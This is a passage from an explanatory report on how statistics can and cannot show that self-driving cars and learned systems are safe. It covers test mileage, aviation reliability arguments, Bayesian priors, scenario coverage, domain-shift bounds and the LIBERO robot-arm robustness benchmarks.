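| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
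|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | under 1 month |

These are minimum distances because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires data on about 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety is harder to measure in safer cars, because they would have to drive even farther to record the same number of deaths.

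They concluded that no company could drive such distances before putting its cars on sale. That still holds for a newcomer, but the largest fleet, Waymo's, has now covered almost all of the shorter distance, 275 million miles, while carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 275 million miles take about sixteen months and 8.8 billion take 44 years.

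Reaching 275 million miles is not enough to complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that there were no deaths and that the same system drove every mile. Waymo's software and service areas have changed over the years. The benchmark also covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, which have about twenty times the average death rate, so a comparison with human drivers on the same streets would be more useful. The decision to let the cars drive alone came before these miles, so it could not have been based on them.

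Engineers use the same arithmetic for driver assistance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examined an example in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even though no component has broken. The example concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB) that brakes for no reason and may cause a crash from behind. This should happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The required test distance without a false braking event is

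distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

where α is 1 minus the confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the car must drive three times as far as people drive, on average, between rear-end collisions. A course made up of situations in which the car ought to brake provides hardly any of this evidence. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods that engineers have proposed for shortening such drives and found none that could fully replace them. A subsidiary of Continental, the car-parts maker, funded the work. A supplier would presumably have welcomed the opposite answer, which makes this one more credible.

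### The older arguments from aviation

Computer scientists had reached similar conclusions about aircraft two decades earlier. The usual requirement for a critical system on an airliner was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

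Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a laboratory testing one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

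Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid impractically long testing. The first is to find and fix bugs until the trend in failures reaches the target. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its chance of failure per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. By extending this trend, they calculated that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. This works well for hardware, where one chip burning out need not affect the next. Independently written programs, though, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that a given set does not would also take an impractical amount of testing.

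Engineers can, however, test a system to very high standards if it receives an input only occasionally and each test is quick, as it may be in simulation. In Butler and Finelli's figures, the testing time falls from over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 16 days for one with a single input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A car's perception software receives frequent inputs, so its testing time is at the long end of this range.

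Littlewood and Strigini asked instead what someone should believe after a long period without failures. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the future period t is as long as the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before the odds of a billion more are even. Better mathematics cannot reduce this requirement, because the test does not contain enough information.

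The same paper considers whether the developer's track record could fill this gap. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent. This result is relevant to the 2026 UN rules, which rely partly on audits of the manufacturer's procedures. A good record is useful, but a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short is far too high for aviation or a large fleet of cars. The calculation also assumes that the new product is of the same sort as the old ones.

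Littlewood and Strigini's argument depends on the observer's lack of prior knowledge. They accept that an observer who starts with strong, well-founded beliefs needs less testing, but they doubt that anyone could justify beliefs that strong for complex software.

### Giving credit for what is already known

A manufacturer usually knows something about its car before the road test begins, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. The assessor can then state, for example, that there is a 95 percent probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. But few people can honestly say how likely every possible failure rate is, and when a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on their guess.

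Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor than a full prior distribution. In Zhao, Robu and colleagues' version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the car has met its engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower, and a lower limit on the failure rate that any real vehicle could achieve. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence, so the result includes no optimism that the assessor did not express.

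The assessor could base θ on simulation results, on experience with similar projects, or on formal checks of a simple backup system that stops the car and contains no machine learning. If the road test then produces no failures, the worst-case prior has just two possibilities. Either the car fails at exactly the rate ε, or it fails at a rate just above p, the limit that the manufacturer wants to claim. The miles needed for 95 percent confidence are approximately

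n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the claim is that the car kills no more often than human drivers, and the company's goal was a car a hundred times safer. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before the road test that the company met its goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. The test only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10 percent needs a factor of 171 and therefore 476 million miles. One who starts at 50 percent needs 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

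The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial belief. Being 90 percent sure, before any driving, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a very strong prior, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues describe justifying such priors as an unsolved problem. No amount of clean driving can justify claiming a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

A single death also greatly increases the distance the method requires. With the floor that Zhao, Robu and colleagues used, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, it rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Once a death has occurred, the worst-case prior is one in which a good car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. An assessor who could justify a higher floor would need fewer miles.

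The approach is already practical for modest targets. Zhao, Robu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, where the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000. With 90 percent prior confidence, the vehicle needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with some 3,000 under the classical formula. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes using the method within safety cases, where others could at least challenge the evidence for the prior.

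Later work dropped the assumption that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that an assessor who doubts that assumption may become more confident in the car if the test includes some failures. A perfect record could mean that the car is very reliable, or that the test kept repeating the same easy situation. A few failures make the second explanation less likely, although each one is also evidence that the car is less reliable.

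### Scenarios or miles

Testing by driving ordinary miles is slow largely because most of them are uneventful. Scenario tests skip the uneventful miles, and the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) is one way to examine what is lost by skipping them. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced this measure, compare the two approaches with long-standing methods in software testing.

Driving on the road is like random testing because the vehicle meets concrete scenarios in roughly their natural proportions, so the zero-failure bound applies directly to the pfs. Scenario tests are like partition testing, in which the tester divides possible inputs into groups and takes some from each. To estimate the pfs from scenario tests, an assessor has to weight each group's result by its share of use, and a fixed course does not provide those shares.

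A run of passes can support a much weaker bound when the tests are not drawn at random from real use. Suppose a developer divides the operational design domain (ODD) into 100 logical scenarios, tests each ten times and gets 1,000 passes. If the tests had been random draws from real use, the pfs would be below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But suppose one scenario makes up 20 percent of actual driving. Only ten tests covered it, so its failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, which alone would put the pfs at about 5 percent. This bound is about seventeen times weaker, even though the developer can report full coverage.

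Accurate results for every scenario require many more runs. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a minimum of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent tests per group of scenarios. Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Keeping the error within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 tests per group, or nearly 74,000 for a hundred groups, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a track. Some failures also matter more than others, so *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies each scenario's crash probability by how often the scenario occurs and by the severity of the crash.

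Developers also test to find bugs, but Zhao and colleagues warn that fixing more bugs need not make a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini, describing data on large systems, put the share at about a third. Scenario tests seem well suited to finding bugs because they concentrate on difficult situations, but a sophisticated test that found only 5,000-year bugs would improve safety less than a simple one that found a few 5-year bugs.

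To compare the approaches, they model a car with a single fault that the developer removes as soon as a test reveals it. If the fault causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios, the expected pfs after t random tests is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

With scenario tests, it is q times the chance that every test in every group misses the fault. Which is lower depends on where the fault lies.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 tests, ten in each of 100 logical scenarios, and that a fault makes the car fail in a tenth of the variations of one scenario. The ten tests of that scenario have a 65 percent chance of finding the fault, however common the scenario is on the road. If the scenario accounts for one in 1,000 real situations, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, so scenario testing is clearly better. If it accounts for one in five, random testing is almost certain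 to find the fault, while scenario testing still misses it 35 percent of the time.

Missing the fault in the common scenario leads to more failures than missing it in the rare one. The fault causes a failure in 1 of 50 real situations in the common scenario, but only 1 of 10,000 in the rare scenario. Missing it in the rare scenario therefore does limited harm per trip, though a large fleet will still encounter the failure. Spreading tests evenly over a list of scenarios risks leaving the more frequent failures in place. A developer who knows the operational profile can reduce that risk by giving common scenarios more runs while still reserving some for rare, dangerous ones.

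## Statistical theory of when results carry over to untested conditions

An assessor can work out how much the gaps in a test course could matter by splitting the risk in use by condition, as in the formula for the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). Each condition contributes its share of use multiplied by the system's failure rate in that condition.

Suppose a car's tests cover only ordinary conditions, but its owners also encounter variations on those conditions and, occasionally, something unlike anything in the tests.

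| Conditions | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (tested) | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Varied (untested) | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Wholly novel (untested) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| All | 100% | | 0.299% |

The car passes 99.99 percent of its tests, and this rate is accurate for ordinary conditions. In use, the car fails about 0.3 percent of the time, 30 times as often as in the tests. Two thirds of its failures come from the 1 percent of use that is wholly novel. Making the car perfect in ordinary conditions would remove only 3 percent of the failures, whereas halving the failure rate in wholly novel conditions would remove a third.

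A real assessor would not know the failure rates in the untested rows, and often would not know the shares either. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a scoring procedure that requires the frequency of every scenario, and assumes that someone else will supply it. Waymo's library of collision-avoidance tests does not include scenario frequencies. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company uses the library to check driving skills, not to estimate an overall crash rate.

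### The worst case

Let c be the share of use that the tests cover, r the failure rate in that share, and u the unknown failure rate in the rest. Then

risk in use = c·r + (1 − c)·u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the risk must lie between c·r and c·r + (1 − c).

In the example, c is 90 percent and r is 0.01 percent, so the risk is between 0.009 and 10.009 percent. Eliminating every failure in the tested conditions would lower the upper limit only to 10 percent. Extending the tests to 99 percent of use, with the same failure rate, would lower it to about 1 percent. The untested conditions account for most of the upper limit until the tests cover 99.99 percent of use.

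The upper limit is very pessimistic because it allows for a car that fails in every untested situation. The pass rate can't show how often the car fails in these situations, but an assessor with other good evidence that it fails in at most a fifth of them could replace 1 − c with 0.2 × (1 − c), which lowers the limit to about 2 percent.

In this formula, c is a share of driving, but developers usually report a share of a list of scenarios. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether the driving data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain (ODD). A list drawn from summer recordings could have full coverage but include no snow. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes and found that 3,702 classes in its most detailed scheme never appeared. Those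 classes could make up a tenth of real driving or almost none of it, so counting them does not give c either.

### Re-weighting the results

If the tests include every condition but in the wrong proportions, the assessor can correct the result. Each run gets a weight:

weight = share of the condition in use ÷ share of the condition in the tests

In the earlier example of automatic emergency braking (AEB), half the tests were in the dark, but only 5 percent of real crossings were. Each daylight run therefore gets a weight of 1.9 and each run in the dark a weight of 0.1, which lowers the failure rate from about 1 percent in the raw results to about 0.2 percent.

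The same correction lets testers concentrate on dangerous situations without overestimating the risk. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) place a car in simulated traffic and make a nearby vehicle behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do. If a manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

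Re-weighting fails for conditions the test did not include. In the opening example, the weight for novel conditions would be 1 percent divided by zero, and no weighting of ordinary runs can reveal a 20 percent failure rate in those conditions. Mohri's lecture course *Advanced Machine Learning* says the equivalent correction to training data requires that every case that occurs in the new setting be possible in the old one, and that the right answer to a given input be the same in both.

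Having only a few test runs in a condition is not much better than having none. If 10 of 1,000 runs cover a condition that makes up 20 percent of use, each of those runs has a weight of 20, so one chance failure raises the estimated risk by 2 percentage points.

Simulated traffic also leaves out some hazards. Liu and colleagues generate crashes from human errors, for example by having a driver overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These errors can lead to sequences of events that nobody scripted, and they consider finding such failures a main benefit. But a fallen tree will not appear unless the model includes falling trees.

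How often a car meets each condition can also depend on the car itself. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to earlier work that took its frequencies from recordings of human drivers. A self-driving car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will meet more sudden cut-ins than the recorded drivers did.

### A bound on errors in a new setting

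Learning theory offers a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when it moves from one setting to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. They call the setting with the labelled data the source, S, and the setting where people will use the classifier the target, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

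ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

A classifier's error rate in the target setting is at most its error rate in the source setting, plus a measure of how much the settings differ, plus λ. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier can achieve.

The distance d is defined by how often pairs of classifiers disagree. For any two classifiers that the developer's method could have produced, the rate of disagreement may differ between the source and the target, and ½·d is the largest such difference for any pair. So h can disagree with the best joint classifier at most ½·d more often in the target than in the source. If the joint classifier is seldom wrong in either setting, the error rate of h can rise by only a little more than ½·d. With an error rate of 1 percent in the source, a ½·d of 5 percent and a λ of 2 percent, the error rate in the target is at most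 8 percent.

An assessor can measure the source error by testing. Estimating the distance requires only unlabelled images from both settings, and is often done by training another classifier to tell the two sets apart. If that classifier does no better than guessing, the settings look alike to classifiers of its type. If it separates the sets perfectly, ½·d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate in the new setting.

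The assessor cannot measure λ beforehand, because that requires correct answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those answers would not need to rely on the source. They ignored λ in their own experiments, where they had reason to think it was small, but it can be large. For example, a classifier that judges from the lane alone whether a car is on the wrong side of the road cannot be right in both France and Britain. The distance is also unknown for conditions that nobody has recorded.

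The bound is also loose. Ben-David and colleagues tested an approximation of it on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on reviews of one type of product, then used them to recognise favourable reviews of clothing. Error rates were higher for more distant product types, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss. An assessor could use the method to decide which of two new cities needs more testing, but could hardly use it to estimate the failure rate in either.

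### Estimating the share never seen

The missing share, 1 − c, sounds impossible to estimate, but a formula that Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, credits to Alan Turing does so from the observations already made:

share of use never yet seen ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 encounters on the road, and 40 types of encounter appear in the log exactly once. The estimated share of further encounters that will be of a new type is 40/10,000, or about one in 250. It equals the chance that an encounter picked at random from the log is of a type that does not appear among the other 9,999.

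If the developer then tested everything in the log and found a failure rate of 0.01 percent, the worst-case risk would be about 0.41 percent. This assumes that the log is a random sample of use, so an estimate from a log recorded in one city during summer would apply only to that city in summer.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n. With 10,000 observations, the typical error in that worst case is 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. The error is probably much smaller when, as here, types seen only once are a tiny part of the log. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value for every possible distribution of types.

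A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. The log will contain thousands of examples of "pedestrian crossing", but nearly every encounter is unique if the type also includes the pedestrian's clothing, the angle and the light. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. The paper began with 14 activities, such as walking. Dividing these by sensor tilt gave 44 types, and dividing them again by movement intensity gave 78. Each division of the same data increased the share in types with few examples.

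Pal and colleagues divided another set of recordings still more finely and found that 95 percent of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for hospital admissions and concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. But the 95 percent depends heavily on how finely they divided the data, since a fine enough division will produce a high figure for almost any data.

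Driving scenarios never repeat exactly, so someone must decide how similar two scenarios have to be to count as the same. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the formula to continuous quantities by counting an observation as already seen if another lies within a chosen distance. Ideally, that distance is small enough that the car behaves alike in all scenarios within it.

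*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) examines how common a category must be for a data set to be likely to include it. A category that makes up 0.03 percent of encounters has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 encounters. The calculation does not show how many rarer categories exist.

### The heavy-tail argument

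The number of rare categories determines whether more testing will help. Koopman (2018), an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, described two scenarios in the NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and its developer tests it for a billion miles, so it meets about 1,000 surprises.

If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the engineers see every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different. Fixing every one eliminates only about 1 percent of the kinds, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

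A distribution is heavy-tailed when there are so many different rare events that, together, they are common. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if the surprises a car meets follow such a distribution, repeatedly driving it and fixing its failures might never make it safe enough, and that the car also needs to detect when it is facing a surprise. Repeating a fixed set of tests does not solve this problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, which holds that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

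The figures are invented, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Surprises may also have more in common than the example implies. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane does not need separate fixes for sofas and ladders. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue from this that testers should not concentrate on rare events.

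A more recent essay, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as a situation that is rare in the training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. It may be a new combination of familiar things. For example, stop signs, poles and pedestrians are all common, but a car should respond differently to a stop sign held by a road worker than to a fixed one that a pedestrian is leaning on. By this definition, every mistake without an equipment defect involves an edge case, so crash records could never be evidence against the claim that edge cases are what matters.

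A developer can test the statistical part of the argument, however, by counting the kinds of surprise that have been seen exactly once. After a billion miles, the car with 100 kinds of surprise would have almost none of these in its log, while the car with 100,000 kinds would have about 990. If most new surprises are still of new kinds, fixing them one by one achieves little.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

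Even a perfectly representative test may not distinguish a model that will cope with new conditions from one that will not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. Which model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets things like the model's starting values.

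Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images. A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate on both tests, but its copies also varied more on altered images than on standard ones. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from their training data.

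These were image classifiers, but developers of driving software also retrain their models, and a new version can match the old one's pass rate and still behave differently in fog. The theory also suggests training several copies of a model and counting how often they disagree on recordings from a new setting, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement is a warning that test results may not carry over to the new setting, but agreement is weaker evidence that they will, since all the copies may make the same mistake.

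### When results do carry over

Extending a result to untested conditions requires an assumption about the system or its use, and some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

**Known physics.** On a given surface, braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so an engineer who has measured stops from 30 and 60 km/h can predict the stop from 90. The engineer can check this approach by writing down predictions for extreme conditions, such as a fully loaded car on a wet road, before measuring them. Physics can also reduce the number of conditions to test, because two roads with the same grip are equivalent for the brakes even if one is grey and the other red. They may not be equivalent for the camera, so this argument applies only to the parts of the car that the physics describes.

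Another part of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that a car which passes one test will very probably pass similar ones. For a vehicle cutting in, similar tests have nearby combinations of gap and closing speed, and the range that counts as nearby shrinks as the required braking gets harder. The method then calculates how confident an assessor can be after a given number of passes. In their example, however, Liu and colleagues assume rather than estimate a probability of 1 that there is no hidden failure near a passed test.

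A tester can check the smoothness assumption by picking new points at random between the passed ones, with more of them where the cases are hardest. If any new point fails, the neighbourhoods assumed safe around the passed points were too large. If they all pass, the formula used for any other run of passes limits how common such failures can be. Experiments that make controlled changes to a known test apply this check to perception, where smoothness is most doubtful.

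**An enforced ODD.** A developer can also shrink the untested share by keeping the car out of conditions it cannot yet handle well. In the opening example, a car that recognised 80 percent of the wholly novel conditions and safely declined to drive in them would cut its risk from 0.3 to about 0.14 percent. Koopman's 2018 talk describes a design in which machine-learned software drives the car, while a simpler conventional program checks that software against fixed limits and triggers a safe response if the software crosses one. This works well for limits on things the car can measure reliably, such as its speed or its position on a map.

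It works less well when the car has to detect that a scene is unusual, because machine learning tends to be over-confident in those cases, as Koopman notes. Testers can check this by staging conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), including some that the developer did not choose, and counting how often the car detects them. Once the car is in service, people should also review a random sample of its raw recordings, since a car that does not recognise a flooded road will not report it.

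## Simulation experiments that change the test

A developer who wants to know whether darkness makes an automatic braking system worse can simulate the same approach to the same pedestrian twice, once in daylight and once in the dark. If the pass rate is lower in the dark over many such pairs, darkness is the cause, because nothing else changed. Crash records from after sunset can't isolate the effect of darkness, because night driving also brings emptier roads and more tired or drunk people.

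Researchers take one trained system, keep the task the same, change one condition and compare the pass rates. They have done this with image classifiers, robot arms and driving software. In simulation they can do thousands of runs without anyone getting hurt. But the size of the drop in pass rate depends partly on how large a change they choose. They also have to check that the changed task is still possible, or they will blame the system for failing at something no system could do.

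The results help answer two separate questions: whether systems score about the same on the changed test as on the original, and whether they rank in the same order. An authority deciding whether to let a robot work near people needs the scores to hold, while a buyer choosing between two robots can often manage with the ranking.

### Image classifiers: lower scores, similar rankings

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two long-used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original instructions for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

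The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the new ImageNet test as on the old one. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the newest classifiers tended to lose the least. They should have lost the most if, as many people had suspected, years of tuning to the same test images had produced gains that would vanish on fresh ones.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how the new images were chosen. The classifiers did slightly better than on the original test when Recht and colleagues used only the images that human labellers had agreed on most. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones for difficulty, but left about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points unexplained. A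 careful attempt to repeat a test can therefore make it harder by accident.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern much more widely. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a new setting. For many data sets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, the points lay close to a straight line. Models were much less accurate in the new setting, but those that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate there too.

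Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship between performance in familiar and new settings for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a different hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe real data on which the models that did better in the familiar setting did worse in the new one. They argue that earlier studies could miss this because of the models they chose to compare. This relationship also doesn't help to choose between models with equal scores, which can differ widely on new data when the training process is underspecified.

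### LIBERO and its altered versions

Some of the clearest evidence now comes from robot manipulation, because many teams test their models on the same simulated tasks and on altered versions of them. In the original test, LIBERO, a simulated robot arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The tasks come in four groups of ten, which vary the spatial relations, objects, goals and task length. Testers usually run each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 runs, and the simulator checks whether each run succeeded.

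Most of the systems tested are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Developers usually train them first on a large mixture of robot recordings, then on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks themselves.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests robots on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, scenery and goal are identical, and only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to see. A robot that had memorised one sequence of movements for each task could do very well.

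Two altered versions appeared in October 2025. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, generated 10,030 variants of the tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change:

- the layout of the objects, with extra objects added or the target moved
- the position and angle of the main camera
- the starting position of the robot's joints
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the background and the table
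- noise in the camera images, such as blur.

LIBERO-PRO makes fewer kinds of change than LIBERO-Plus. Both reword instructions and change the surroundings, but only LIBERO-PRO changes the colour, texture or size of the objects. Most changes in LIBERO-Plus affect what the robot sees or where it starts, while some in LIBERO-PRO change what it has to do. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, so that the old movement leads to the wrong one, and gives the robot new tasks in a scene it has been trained on, for instance by naming a different object to pick up.

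### How much unchanged models lose

In 2026, several teams each tested a single trained copy of their model on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, without training it on the altered tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for three of these models.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Changed lighting | Changed camera | Changed starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0 | 82.5 | 97.6 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
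| ABot-M0 (retrained) | 96.75 | 80.03 | 94.92 | 65.67 | 60.77 |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 59.8 | 48.2 |

The first model comes from the carmaker Li Auto, which describes it in the report *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026). The second is an existing design that Ma, Chen and colleagues retrained with a different language model inside it (*RoboSeed*, 2026). Lee, Kim and colleagues built the third (*Dynin-Robotics*, 2026).

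MachEmbodied-U0 fails about 1 run in 100 on LIBERO and more than 1 in 6 on LIBERO-Plus. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with 10,030 runs it is below one percentage point.

The 82.5 percent is not a forecast of how often the robot would succeed in a real kitchen. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or up to 75 degrees around it. A camera bolted to a factory wall will hardly ever move that far, but a robot in a home may well start each job from a new position. A forecast would require re-weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use (an operational profile), which LIBERO-Plus does not supply.

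LIBERO-Plus also runs each variant only once, so its results give little evidence of whether a robot that succeeded would succeed again. Ma and colleagues accidentally obtained two results for each of 101 variants, and the two results differed for three of them.

### Why some changes matter more than others

Changing the lighting lowers the scores of MachEmbodied-U0 and ABot-M0 by less than two percentage points each. Moving the camera lowers both by about 30 points, and a new starting state lowers MachEmbodied-U0's score by 23 points and ABot-M0's by 36. Fei and colleagues found the same broad pattern in the ten models they tested in 2025, and ran further experiments to find out why.

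Replacing all the camera images with black frames cut success almost to zero, so the models do need camera input. With only the main camera blacked out and the small camera on the robot's wrist still working, three models succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. The wrist camera views the object from close up, where a change in the room's lighting makes less difference. Models without a wrist camera did much worse in changed light, often losing more than 50 points.

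Adding objects to the table had little effect on most models' performance, but moving the target reduced it a lot. This suggests that the models had learned where the target usually is more than what it looks like. In a starker example, Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for where it normally stood and closed on empty air.

OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models of 2025, coped with reworded instructions because it largely ignored them. Its success rate fell by only about 16 points when Fei and colleagues rewrote the instructions. When they deleted the instructions entirely, its success rate on the group of tasks about objects barely changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero because the robot still fetched the soup. A small drop in any robustness test is evidence of robustness only if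 the right action should stay the same under the changed condition and the system actually uses the information that changed.

Fei and colleagues also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes, and it consistently did worse than it would have if the effects of the two changes were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80 percent of a model's successes intact and another leaves 70 percent, independent effects would leave 56 percent when both occur. Tests that change one condition at a time show which change causes a failure, but they will underestimate the loss when conditions change together, such as when the light is poor and someone has knocked the camera.

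### When the task itself changes

For the first LIBERO-PRO results, Zhou and colleagues tested three models that had scored above 90 percent on LIBERO. When objects were in new positions or the task was new, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. The third, π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks when positions changed, but averaged about 11 percent over both kinds of change and all four groups.

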